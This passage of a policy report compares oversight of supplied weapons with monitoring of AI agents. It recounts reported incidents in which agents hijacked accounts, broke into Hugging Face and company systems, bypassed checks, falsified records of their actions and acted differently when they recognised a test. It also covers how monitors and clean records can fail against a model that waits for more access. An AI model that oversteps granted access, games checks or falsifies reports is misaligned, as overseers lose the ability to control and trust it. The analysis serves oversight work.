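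The review did not reveal everything. In September, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher in Germany, found that OpenAI's agents had taken over two Hugging Face users' accounts on 13 May and sent the site unusually formatted files. The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* reports that other researchers thought the agents were looking for a way in, though they saw no evidence of a breach. OpenAI replied that it had already disclosed the 13 May event. Its August report does mention an agent using one exposed credential that day to look for a file, but the researchers said the probing went further.

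Wiedermann-Moeller argues that catching this in May could have prevented the attack in July. That is possible, but a team did notice unauthorised internet access in May, and the attack still happened.

Other companies have had similar incidents. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during wrongly configured security tests going back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). In the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Meta also reported that a model had hacked a real system during testing (Sabin, *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, 2026). DT Next also names Google and notes that the three companies did not know about the attacks while they were happening.

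The table below compares the delays. Willison gives the dates for what OpenAI disclosed in a conference talk on 5 August.

| Incident | Event | Discovery | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude models breached three organisations | From April | By 30 July | 30 July |
| OpenAI agents probed Hugging Face through two users' accounts | 13 May | September | September |
| OpenAI agents reached the internet through Artifactory | 26 May | Around 26 May | 5 August |
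| OpenAI agents took control of Artifactory | 26 June | 5 July | 5 August |
| OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face | 11 July | By 13 July (Hugging Face), 20 July (OpenAI) | 16 July |
| OpenAI agents broke into the company's own cloud systems | 19 July | 19 July | 5 August |

Outsiders were the first to discover the probing in May and the attack in July. OpenAI's staff or security tools found the other three OpenAI incidents within about nine days, but the public did not hear about them for two to ten weeks. All of these discoveries came too late to prevent the incidents.

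Outside researchers have since linked OpenAI's agents to activity on a dormant German wiki and on RubyGems, a public store of software packages. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI acknowledged some such incidents only after others had made them public. Outsiders could find these cases because the agents left traces on systems that OpenAI does not control. When agents misbehave entirely inside a company's network, as they did on Artifactory in May, outsiders depend on the company to search its logs and publish the results.

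## Which blind spots the two kinds of monitoring share, and which they do not

Arms monitoring and AI monitoring sometimes fail in the same way, with problems discovered by someone other than the people responsible for monitoring. Hugging Face noticed OpenAI's agents before OpenAI did, and the misuse of the Jeeps in Guatemala came to light without an inspector. But an engineer at OpenAI can usually look up what an agent did on a particular night, which nobody at the Pentagon can do for a Jeep.

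### Published comparisons and their critics

Most published comparisons between arms and AI concern nuclear weapons. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. One of these is Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), which applies the history of nuclear inspections to possible treaties on AI development that needs very large numbers of specialised chips. Baker argued that, with some preparation, states could reduce the foreseeable problems to a level that nuclear arms control had handled successfully. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes this view but warns that every such analogy has significant limitations.

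*How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) used data on 33 treaties and found that inspectors from international bodies relied on remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as inspectors the treaty states sent to each other. The paper recommends continuous monitoring for AI as well, with site visits as a backstop.

These works are about how states could check each other's AI development. A treaty inspector would count chips or look for an undeclared training run, while a developer's monitor reviews what an agent did. None of the works named here compares checks on supplied arms with the monitoring of AI agents, so the comparison below is this report's own.

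*Surrogate Warfare*, Krieg and Rickli's book on proxy war, treats militias and autonomous machines together, as substitutes to which states pass the burdens of war. In a review of the book, Williams (2020) writes that states that use human proxies give up some control and have to let those proxies pursue some of their own aims. Machines may instead escape control because they act too fast for people to follow.

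Critics think arms are a poor guide to AI. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) objects that AI has uses throughout the economy, that people can copy models, and that there is no ingredient like plutonium for governments to withhold. It recommends learning from bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization instead. An article on the legal site Just Security makes an objection closer to arms sales, arguing that American export rules suit separate transfers between known parties and fit badly with a system that produces new output on demand for users who may be anonymous.

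Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, calls the analogy "methodological, not strategic". Arms control offers ways of thinking about secrecy and doubt, but rivals in AI may never accept the rough equality that some nuclear agreements rested on. Hatz goes further and argues that a comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ, because we learn something by discovering that a nuclear policy would fail for AI. That is fair, but it makes the analogy almost impossible to refute. It is more informative to check, for each supposed likeness, whether the failures have the same cause and would respond to the same remedy.

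### Gaps in coverage and in what the checks look at

The table sets five proposed likenesses against the five steps between misconduct and the next decision.

| Blind spot | Step that fails | Arms | AI agents | How far the likeness holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activity outside the rules of coverage | 1. Coverage | Jeeps outside Golden Sentry | Security tests outside OpenAI's monitoring | Closely, but a developer can extend coverage more cheaply |
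| Checks that miss use or combined effect | 2. Looking at the right thing | Counts that cannot show where a truck went | Approval of each action separately | Superficially, because the developer usually has the missing information |
| Evidence from the watched party | 3. Recording | Ukraine's loss reports | Chains of thought, altered transcripts | Only if the agent hides its reasoning or can change the log |
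| Discovery by outsiders | 1 to 3 | Missiles traced from Islamic State | The attack on Hugging Face | Only for what agents do on outside systems |
| Warnings without follow-up | 4 and 5. Investigation and decision | Cases closed without findings | OpenAI's warnings in May and June | Most closely |

Golden Sentry did not cover the Jeeps because of the law under which the Pentagon had given them, while OpenAI's monitoring did not cover its security tests because the company thought other work was riskier. Arms treaties have similar gaps. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), a research centre at Uppsala University, examined 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021 and found that 40 percent of the weapons they regulate have no oversight.

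Both kinds of monitoring share this blind spot because somebody has to decide in advance what to check, and can guess wrong. There is no sign that Guatemala chose the Jeeps because they were exempt, or that OpenAI's agents knew about the gap in monitoring. The agents expected a scorer to read their transcripts. A recipient or an agent that knew where the checks stopped could do more damage, even through a smaller gap.

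Both kinds of monitoring could be extended to cover what they miss, but this takes different resources. By August, OpenAI had extended its monitoring to tool-using tests of its strongest models, using roughly 20 percent more computing on those runs. The Pentagon would need more staff and the cooperation of every recipient.

The two cases in the second row are less alike than they appear. The Pentagon has no record of how recipients use their trucks, so it would need new sources of information. OpenAI already had a record of what its long-running model did, but needed a monitor that read the actions together.

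The State Department had guidance on responding to incidents of civilian harm, which came closer to a check on use. In December 2025 the department told GAO that it no longer implements this guidance, because no statute required the guidance and the department would not have had enough resources. A month later it added that it still tracks such incidents to inform its reviews of arms transfers.

Trucks are nevertheless a better comparison for AI than some of the weapons in the published work. Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out that sarin has no civilian use, whereas the same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. Finding sarin is therefore enough to establish a violation, but an inspector who finds chips still has to judge what they are for. The same is true of a donated truck or an agent's password.

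A monitor that reads whole trajectories one at a time can still miss their combined effect. Wijk and colleagues report that in the days before the attack on Hugging Face, one agent sent out hundreds of assignments, and the agents that accepted them often passed part of the work on. Those agents discussed their plans openly, but others could divide a harmful project carefully enough that no single trajectory looked harmful.

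### Evidence from the watched party and from outsiders

Both kinds of monitoring use the monitored party's own account, since Ukraine's forces reported their own losses and an agent writes its own chain of thought. Trusting such accounts failed under the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no formal process for inspections. The Soviet Union secretly developed biological weapons until defectors exposed the programme. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) suggests that over-reliance on self-reporting contributed to this failure.

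An agent's log is normally better evidence than a loss report because the developer's software records the agent's actions whether or not the agent mentions them. An officer writes a loss report for someone else to read, whereas an agent writes its chain of thought mainly to work out what to do next, so the chain of thought is often candid, as it was during the attack on Hugging Face.

Both advantages can fail. GPT-6 Astra reveals less in its chain of thought than earlier models, and some of the agents in July falsified records of their actions. A developer with a falsified log is worse off than the Pentagon was in Ukraine, where an officer could submit a false report but could not edit the American database. The developer's best protection is a second record on a system the agents cannot reach.

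Outsiders may discover the misuse of supplied weapons, but they can discover only some of what AI agents do. Recipients use weapons in the street or on a battlefield, where a journalist, an enemy or an investigator from Conflict Armament Research may come across them. Agents inside a company do much of their work on its own network, where no outsider would notice an agent quietly sabotaging an experiment. A lack of outside complaints is therefore less reassuring about a company's agents than about supplied weapons.

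Outsiders also find it harder to trace an AI agent to its source than to trace a weapon. A missile leaves the factory with a serial number, but Hugging Face could tell only that AI agents were attacking it, not which model they used. A developer that searches its own logs, however, can learn far more than a weapons tracer can from a buyer's paperwork.

METR wants independent investigators to have the same access. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, this would let them run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. If companies agreed, an outside investigator of AI agents would have much better evidence than an arms tracer, who often gets no reply to letters.

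### Warnings that nobody acts on

Kolt (2025) points out in *Governing AI Agents* that monitoring identifies problems but does not penalise or prevent them. The State Department closed 43 cases without recording their status or findings. An OpenAI team learned in May that agents had reached the internet without permission, and agents kept using the same server.

The failure to act on warnings is the closest of the five similarities because it has little to do with technology. At OpenAI, as in the American government, the people who saw a warning often lacked the authority or information to act on it. Acting also meant harming relations with an ally or disrupting a testing schedule.

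Some treaties let a state demand a "challenge inspection" of a suspected violator, but Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that states tend not to do so when the violator has a powerful patron. For AI, they propose that unusual computing activity should trigger an inspection automatically, so that no state has to make the accusation.

OpenAI's August rule has a similar purpose. It makes a pause the default after a serious alert, so no one has to argue for one, but people still have to respond, and in September they were slow to do so.

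### What an AI developer can do that an arms supplier cannot

OpenAI withdrew access to its long-running model after the model misbehaved, but the Pentagon had no authority to take back the misused Jeeps. A developer that runs its own model can stop it immediately, restrict its tools or return to an earlier version, without asking a foreign government.

An AI developer can replay an incident with new safeguards in place, although the model may choose differently the second time. Nobody can rerun the events at El Estor with tracking devices on the Jeeps. For the most thorough investigations, METR suggests experiments that remove parts of a model's training data to see how those parts affect its behaviour. An arms supplier can also change a recipient's training, but it has no identical army without that change to compare the results against.

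A developer that reads its own logs does not risk exposing secrets to an outside inspector, a problem that has troubled arms control for decades. In 1963, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev proposed three on-site inspections a year under a complete ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. As Daley explains, inspections offered assurance but also opportunities for espionage. The treaty signed that year left out underground tests, the kind that needed intrusive inspection. The problem returns for developers when outsiders want to see the logs, as OpenAI's redactions of the Hugging Face inquiry showed.

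A developer loses most of these advantages when others run the model. If a company publishes a model for anyone to download, it cannot record what people do with their copies or take them back. In some ways, it is worse off than an arms supplier. The United States knows which government received its missiles and has a right to count them, and the recipient can't quickly duplicate them. Export controls offer limited help because they generally exempt information in the public domain, according to the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI.

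A customer who uses a model on the developer's servers is an intermediate case. The developer can still cut the customer off, but it may not know who the customer is or what happens to the output.

Being able to stop an agent also helps less once the agent has acted on someone else's system. OpenAI withdrew its model's entry from a public contest, but other participants had already read the idea. OpenAI's logs can record what an agent sent to another company's server, but may not record everything that happened there as a result.

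Depending on AI agents can weaken a developer's position even when it keeps full control of them. Kolt notes that shutting down agents may be costly if they do important work, and that some might be able to resist. A company whose researchers use agents every day may hesitate to stop them, much as the United States hesitates to cut off arms to an ally.

### What makes agents harder to watch

The fastest diversion in Conflict Armament Research's study of Islamic State took up to 59 days. OpenAI's agents spread from one Hugging Face server to several groups of machines in less than 13 hours. Daley warns that a treaty that detects a forbidden training run only after someone has copied the finished model provides "information, not a warning". A monitor that reads an agent's log the next morning has the same limitation.

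Methods for monitoring agents also go out of date quickly. Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that the 1997 chemical weapons inspection rules still largely hold, while AI capabilities change in cycles of 6 to 24 months. OpenAI's argument in March that its models could not control their chain of thought was much weaker by September.

Agents can also recruit one another with unusual ease. A storekeeper who wants to sell missiles may need accomplices, any of whom could inform on him, and it took defectors to expose the Soviet biological weapons programme. In July, more than 50 agents joined their main message board within a few hours of the first message. In the transcripts that the outside researchers reviewed, no agent tried to alert a person, perhaps because agents with the same training tend to make the same choice.

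The monitor is another weak point. An embassy official may go easy on a host government to protect the relationship, but is unlikely to make the same mistakes as that government's soldiers. AI models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with a third if they had picked wrong answers at random.

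Models from the same company made somewhat more similar errors. Errors also coincided more among the most accurate models, even those from different companies. A developer that uses a competitor's strongest model as a monitor may therefore get less independence than it hoped for. The 60 percent figure comes from multiple-choice questions, which are very different from misconduct, so it cannot be applied directly to monitoring. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) provides some evidence from monitoring itself, finding that models judged actions more leniently when the actions appeared to be their own.

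### Known interests and disputed aims

Arms suppliers can usually work out much of what a recipient wants. Ukraine needed its missiles and the next shipment, and the UAE wanted more armoured vehicles. A government also has a reputation with other suppliers and will normally still be there for the next sale. All this gives the supplier something to bargain with, but it did not prevent the misuse in Guatemala, and not every storekeeper shares the government's interests.

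People disagree about whether AI agents have comparable interests. One view is that they have no lasting aims and misbehave mostly out of excessive zeal or incompetence. In early 2025, Kolt saw only limited, though growing, evidence that AI agents pursue self-interest, and argued that the harm they do often comes from incompetence. OpenAI's observation in March that its agents were mostly obsessed with completing the task fits this view. The attack on Hugging Face partly fits it too, since the agents were trying to pass a test.

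Others think that models may have aims that outlast a task, or may soon acquire them. Kolt cites research on models that scheme or pretend to share their developers' aims. The Hugging Face attack also offers some support for this view. Wijk and colleagues found that some agents joined experiments that helped the group, even though they risked failing their own tasks by doing so, which would be odd for an agent that aimed only to raise its own score.

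That is still weak evidence of a lasting aim. The agents may have learned to cooperate during training, and a habit can carry over from one task to the next without a plan. A persistent habit of evading restrictions is dangerous for the developer whether or not the agents are following a plan, but agents acting out of habit are less likely than agents with a plan to stop whenever someone is watching.

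*Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) points out that anyone who wants to change an agent's incentives must understand what "motivates" it or assume that it responds as people do. If an agent has no lasting aims, a threat to withhold access next month will not improve its behaviour today, but the agent also has no reason to behave well now in order to misuse greater access later. An agent with lasting aims might have that reason, just as a government might keep to its agreements until a large arms delivery arrives.

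Kolt warns that building agents to fear punishment could backfire. An agent that valued its own money would have a conflict of interest with its user, and one that valued its own freedom might resist a shutdown. The company that built the agent already has a reputation and needs repeat business. Customers and governments can therefore put pressure on OpenAI or Anthropic, much as an arms supplier puts pressure on a recipient, and leave the company to retrain or restrict the agent.

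## How much a clean record proves before the next grant

An agent that is waiting for more access before it misbehaves can leave the same logs as one that simply behaves well. A clean record is still some evidence, and its strength is fairly easy to calculate if the agent's conduct stays the same over time.

### A thousand checks without a finding

Suppose a supplier makes n random checks, each on one depot or one agent's task, and finds no misconduct. Let p be the share of depots or tasks with misconduct, and d the chance that a check detects misconduct where it exists. Each check then has probability pd of finding misconduct, so the chance that all n find none is (1 − pd)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−npd). The 95 percent upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5 percent. Because e^(−3) is about 0.05, the bound is about 3/(nd).

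| Checks that found nothing | d = 0.9 | d = 0.5 | d = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.3% | 6% | 30% |
| 1,000 | 0.33% | 0.6% | 3% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 0.06% | 0.3% |

Ten thousand poor checks therefore prove about as much as a thousand good ones. The supplier cannot work out d from the clean record, because a thousand checks without a finding could mean that misconduct is rare and the checks are good, or that misconduct is common and the checks are poor. It has to measure d separately, using known cases of misconduct. For American checks on how recipients use trucks, d may be close to zero. If it were 0.3 percent, a thousand clean checks would be consistent with misuse at every base.

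Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for hidden misconduct, separates the same two questions in *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026). It wants developers to show that a model never tried to subvert their controls during internal use, and that they would have detected the reasoning behind such an attempt. OpenAI reported in March that its monitor had raised no alerts at the highest level, but how much this supports the first claim depends on whether OpenAI would have detected such reasoning.

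The checks also have to be independent. If a thousand tasks consist of 50 groups of 20 nearly identical tasks, the supplier has closer to 50 independent checks, and the bound rises above 6 percent even with d at 0.9.

Finally, the bound applies only to the activity from which the supplier drew its sample. Suppose the checks cover 90 percent of an agent's work and the bound there is 0.33 percent. If nothing is known about the other 10 percent, misconduct could affect as much as 10.3 percent of the agent's work. The unchecked part may well differ from the checked part, even if nobody is hiding anything. In Ukraine the unchecked part included the weapons at the front, and at OpenAI it included unusual local setups and, until August, many security tests.

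### A recipient that waits

The formula assumes that conduct stays the same after the grant, but a grant changes what the recipient can do. Bayes' rule, which updates a probability given new evidence, shows how much depends on this assumption. The numbers here are illustrative.

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 recipients are unreliable, and that reliable recipients always have a clean record. If the checks have an 80 percent chance of catching each unreliable recipient during a trial, they catch 80 and miss 20. That leaves 920 recipients with clean records, 20 of which are unreliable. A clean record therefore reduces the risk that a recipient is unreliable from 10 percent to about 2.2 percent.

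If the unreliable recipients all behave well until the stakes rise, all 1,000 will finish the trial with clean records, and the risk that any one of them is unreliable will still be 10 percent.

A mixture is more realistic. If 50 of the unreliable recipients are careless and 50 are patient, the checks catch 40 of the careless ones. That leaves 60 unreliable recipients among the 960 with clean records, or about 6.3 percent. A longer trial might catch all the careless ones, but the 50 patient ones would remain, so the risk would still be 5.3 percent.

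A recipient can also change its conduct without planning to. The first allegation that American agencies reviewed about the Guatemalan Jeeps came about five years after deliveries began, when a commission was reportedly investigating the president's campaign finances. Similarly, if an AI agent has never had the password to a customer database, its record doesn't show how it would use that access.

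With AI, the clean record may belong to an earlier version of the model than the one getting more access. OpenAI's head of safety systems said GPT-6.1 Astra did worse on alignment tests than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, according to a Wall Street Journal interview quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. A developer that gave each new version the same access as its predecessor would have missed this decline.

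### Do models act differently when they recognise a test?

The most direct evidence comes from a 2025 study by OpenAI and Apollo Research of covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to its task. The researchers trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to read and reason about rules against such behaviour before acting. According to The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure*, the evaluation used 26 test set-ups with more than 180 environments. The rate of covert actions fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent for o3, and from 8.7 percent to 0.3 percent for o4-mini.

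However, the models often wrote in their chains of thought that they were probably being tested. Covert actions increased when the researchers removed these thoughts and decreased when they added similar ones. This is better evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed the models' apparent belief and saw their behaviour change. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) accepts that the models' growing awareness of tests may have distorted the results.

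Suppose a model recognises 80 percent of tests and behaves perfectly in those, but acts covertly in 2 percent of the others. Its measured rate of covert action would be 0.4 percent. In real use, if it never suspected a test, the rate would be 2 percent, five times as high.

In another part of the study, the researchers gave a model a hidden goal of sabotaging a hypothetical "GPT-5". Later training suppressed the sabotage, but prompts designed to provoke it brought it back. The model could therefore have had a clean record on ordinary tests and still been capable of sabotage. The experiment shows that this is possible, but it doesn't measure how often it happens, because the researchers planted the goal.

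More recent evidence points the other way. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models which often reason about how they are being judged respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, which OpenAI found somewhat surprising. One possible reason is that a model treats a warning in a test as part of the puzzle and tries to get round it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face also behaved worse partly because they expected a scorer to judge them.

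A developer therefore can't correct its test results by assuming that models always behave worse in real use. But OpenAI also found that models with better test scores tended to behave better in real use, so the tests may show which of two models is safer without showing whether either is safe enough for more access.

Neither study found a model holding back to gain more access later. They show that a model's behaviour can depend on what it believes about its situation, which makes holding back possible in principle. Detecting it would be much harder, because the model would do nothing wrong during the trial.

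### What staged grants can still reveal

A defender of staged grants could reply that most of the misconduct found so far was careless or impatient. The agents in the Hugging Face attack discussed their plans openly, and OpenAI's long-running model told the user in its comments that it was bypassing a check. A trial with limited access can catch agents like these before they get access to anything more valuable.

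Granting access in stages also makes it harder for an agent to wait for a real opportunity to misbehave, because it has to behave well at every stage and then recognise the opportunity when it comes. Developers often replace models within months, so it may never come. This is a good reason to keep the steps small, but it doesn't justify a large final step. The lack of known cases of agents waiting this way isn't very reassuring either, because monitors mostly catch clumsy agents.

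In *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026), OpenAI describes how it widens access to a model in stages. A model starts in an isolated research environment, moves to practical work inside the company, and then goes to customers. Each move requires a safety review. During training, OpenAI relies heavily on isolation and monitoring because it is less sure of the model's alignment. As access widens, alignment and other controls become more important.

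This order is sensible, but it makes OpenAI rely more on a model's good intentions just as the model enters conditions in which OpenAI hasn't tested them. Continued monitoring reduces the risk. OpenAI says it now monitors its frontier models in most internal and external settings, including all internal uses with tools.

A mistaken judgement also does less harm if the developer can revoke the access it granted, as OpenAI could with the access it restored after the replay test. Revoking access helps only if someone notices the misconduct before the agent does something permanent, such as sending private data to a stranger. A developer could therefore let an agent edit a copy of a database long before letting it send anything out of the company.

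Arms suppliers have tried this mainly by holding back deliveries, as the Pentagon did with 38 Jeeps for Guatemala's task forces. Splitting an order into several shipments would give a supplier more chances to stop deliveries, though the recipient would keep whatever had arrived.

### Planted violations and surprise checks

A developer can estimate d with synthetic attacks, as GovAI recommends. If it plants 60 among an agent's ordinary transcripts and staff find 54, the estimate is 90 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 80 to 96 percent. If d is 80 percent, the bottom of that range, a thousand clean checks would give a bound of about 0.4 percent. Anthropic's test with five planted transcripts was far too small for this calculation.

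It also helps to search real transcripts for misconduct that the monitors missed. METR plans to do this for OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, according to terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The two organisations have also provisionally agreed on another assessment of OpenAI's monitors.

None of the American arms audits discussed in earlier sections describes officials planting violations. The inspector general's samples in Ukraine came closest, but they measured only whether anyone had counted the weapons and didn't test whether a count would have exposed a theft. A supplier could ask a friendly government to move three launchers out of a depot before the yearly inspection, without telling the inspectors, and see whether the inspectors report the launchers missing. It could also test monitoring of use by having the recipient drive a truck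 outside its permitted area for a week.

Surprise checks help catch a recipient that complies only when it expects an inspection. American teams normally announce their visits, and even a surprise visit would need the recipient's cooperation. A developer can read an agent's log at any time, but an agent may recognise a test it was not told about.

OpenAI proposed in September that developers track how often models recognise tests and set thresholds at which this would block further progress. This is useful because a clean result means less if the model knew it was in a test. But a surprise check won't expose a recipient that behaves well, watched or not, until it has more to gain. To test for this, a developer could stage a mock grant, in which the agent believes it has received wider access. Arms suppliers can't do the same, because they can't realistically pretend to deliver missiles. The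 mock grant would have to be convincing, and OpenAI warns that test environments that seemed realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators can examine evidence that does not depend on an agent's conduct. Training that rewarded a model for getting round its developers' controls is a reason for concern even if the model's record is clean. Access to training is therefore especially useful for detecting a model that might wait until it has more permissions before misbehaving. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research argues that tests of finished models could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack, because it arose much earlier in development.

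In September, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access similar to an employee's. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team this access and that METR would publish its results. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture meets this standard less well than METR. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic pays for Accenture's evaluation, and the two companies already had a joint business group. Accenture is large enough not to need Anthropic's money, but it still has a commercial relationship to protect.

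OpenAI announced its first four evaluators on 16 November, with much narrower terms than the September promise suggested.

| Evaluator | What it will examine | Important limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could subvert their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | OpenAI can withhold information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons |
| METR | Misconduct in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and later its monitors | The alignment assessment initially covers one run |
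| Transluce | OpenAI's own alignment tests | It may not publish results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | The main audience is OpenAI's researchers |

*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has access "not comparable" to an employee's. The pilot lasts six weeks from early December. OpenAI decides whether to grant any further access that Transluce requests, but Transluce can publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce will also give its full findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

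Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seem to have permission to talk to employees (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied in the same article that no standards yet exist for such work and that evaluators can ask to speak to staff it has not already approved. Internal messages would be particularly useful for finding out whether staff had acted on earlier warnings, which the inquiry into the Hugging Face attack did not cover.

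By early December, OpenAI and Apollo Research were arguing in public. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI had interpreted the whole evaluation as covering one part of one model's training. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the planned access, which included transcripts, monitors and contact with staff, and that Apollo could ask for more. Neither side has publicly identified a request that OpenAI refused, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026). Nightingale expects Apollo will probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion.

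Such a report would still be useful if it explained what Apollo could not check. Mowshowitz quotes Apollo as saying it may explain how redactions affect its conclusions. This improves on last summer's pilot review of OpenAI's monitoring, in which METR and Redwood Research could not independently disclose redactions, according to The Straits Times.

Arms monitoring has had outside inspectors for much longer than AI monitoring has. GAO and the Pentagon's inspector general are independent of the staff who run Golden Sentry, and they found the faulty lists in Central America and the late counts in Ukraine. They work for the American government, but they don't need a contract with the agency they examine. Apollo Research warns in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that inspections may achieve little if their findings don't affect decisions. The slow response to some of GAO's recommendations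 supports that warning.

### Safety cases and consequences set in advance

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe to use in a particular setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the practice to industries where failures can be deadly. The developer has to explain why its evidence supports the decision. If that evidence is a clean record, the developer would have to state how many checks it made, what they covered, how it measured d, and why it expects the same conduct after the grant.

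OpenAI's proposal of 29 September applies this idea to reinforcement learning. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the company recommends storing transcripts where nobody can alter them, testing whether agents can escape, and automatically pausing a run after a serious alert. But the guidelines do not cover the use of a finished model inside or outside the company, where many of the largest grants of access take place. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that they could not yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

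By 18 November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. Transluce's terms include access to safety case documents, so outsiders should be able to judge some of them. Mowshowitz was unsure the September plan would be enough but thought fully implementing it would be a large improvement.

Even with a good safety case, someone must decide what happens when the evidence falls short. A company that decides this in advance doesn't have to debate it internally a week before a product launch. On 30 November, OpenAI's leaders proposed that all leading developers agree on capability thresholds and demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each one. According to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), the first threshold would focus on whether developers can reliably monitor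 a model. Under a shared rule, a company that paused would not automatically lose ground to its rivals.

American arms law has imposed a consequence of this kind for decades by banning sales after a substantial violation. But officials can leave a case undecided, and they approved at least $46 billion in new sales to recipients under investigation. A milder rule might work better. For example, the government could pause new sales of the same type of weapon until it records a finding, and set a deadline for doing so. Recipients would have less reason to hide violations than if they risked a complete ban, and officials would have a reason to finish the investigation.

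AI thresholds could have the same weakness if each company decides for itself whether it has crossed one. OpenAI suggests defining them partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, but its chief scientist acknowledges that the values are hard to compare between companies. Outsiders cannot verify the figures OpenAI has published, and the proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits.
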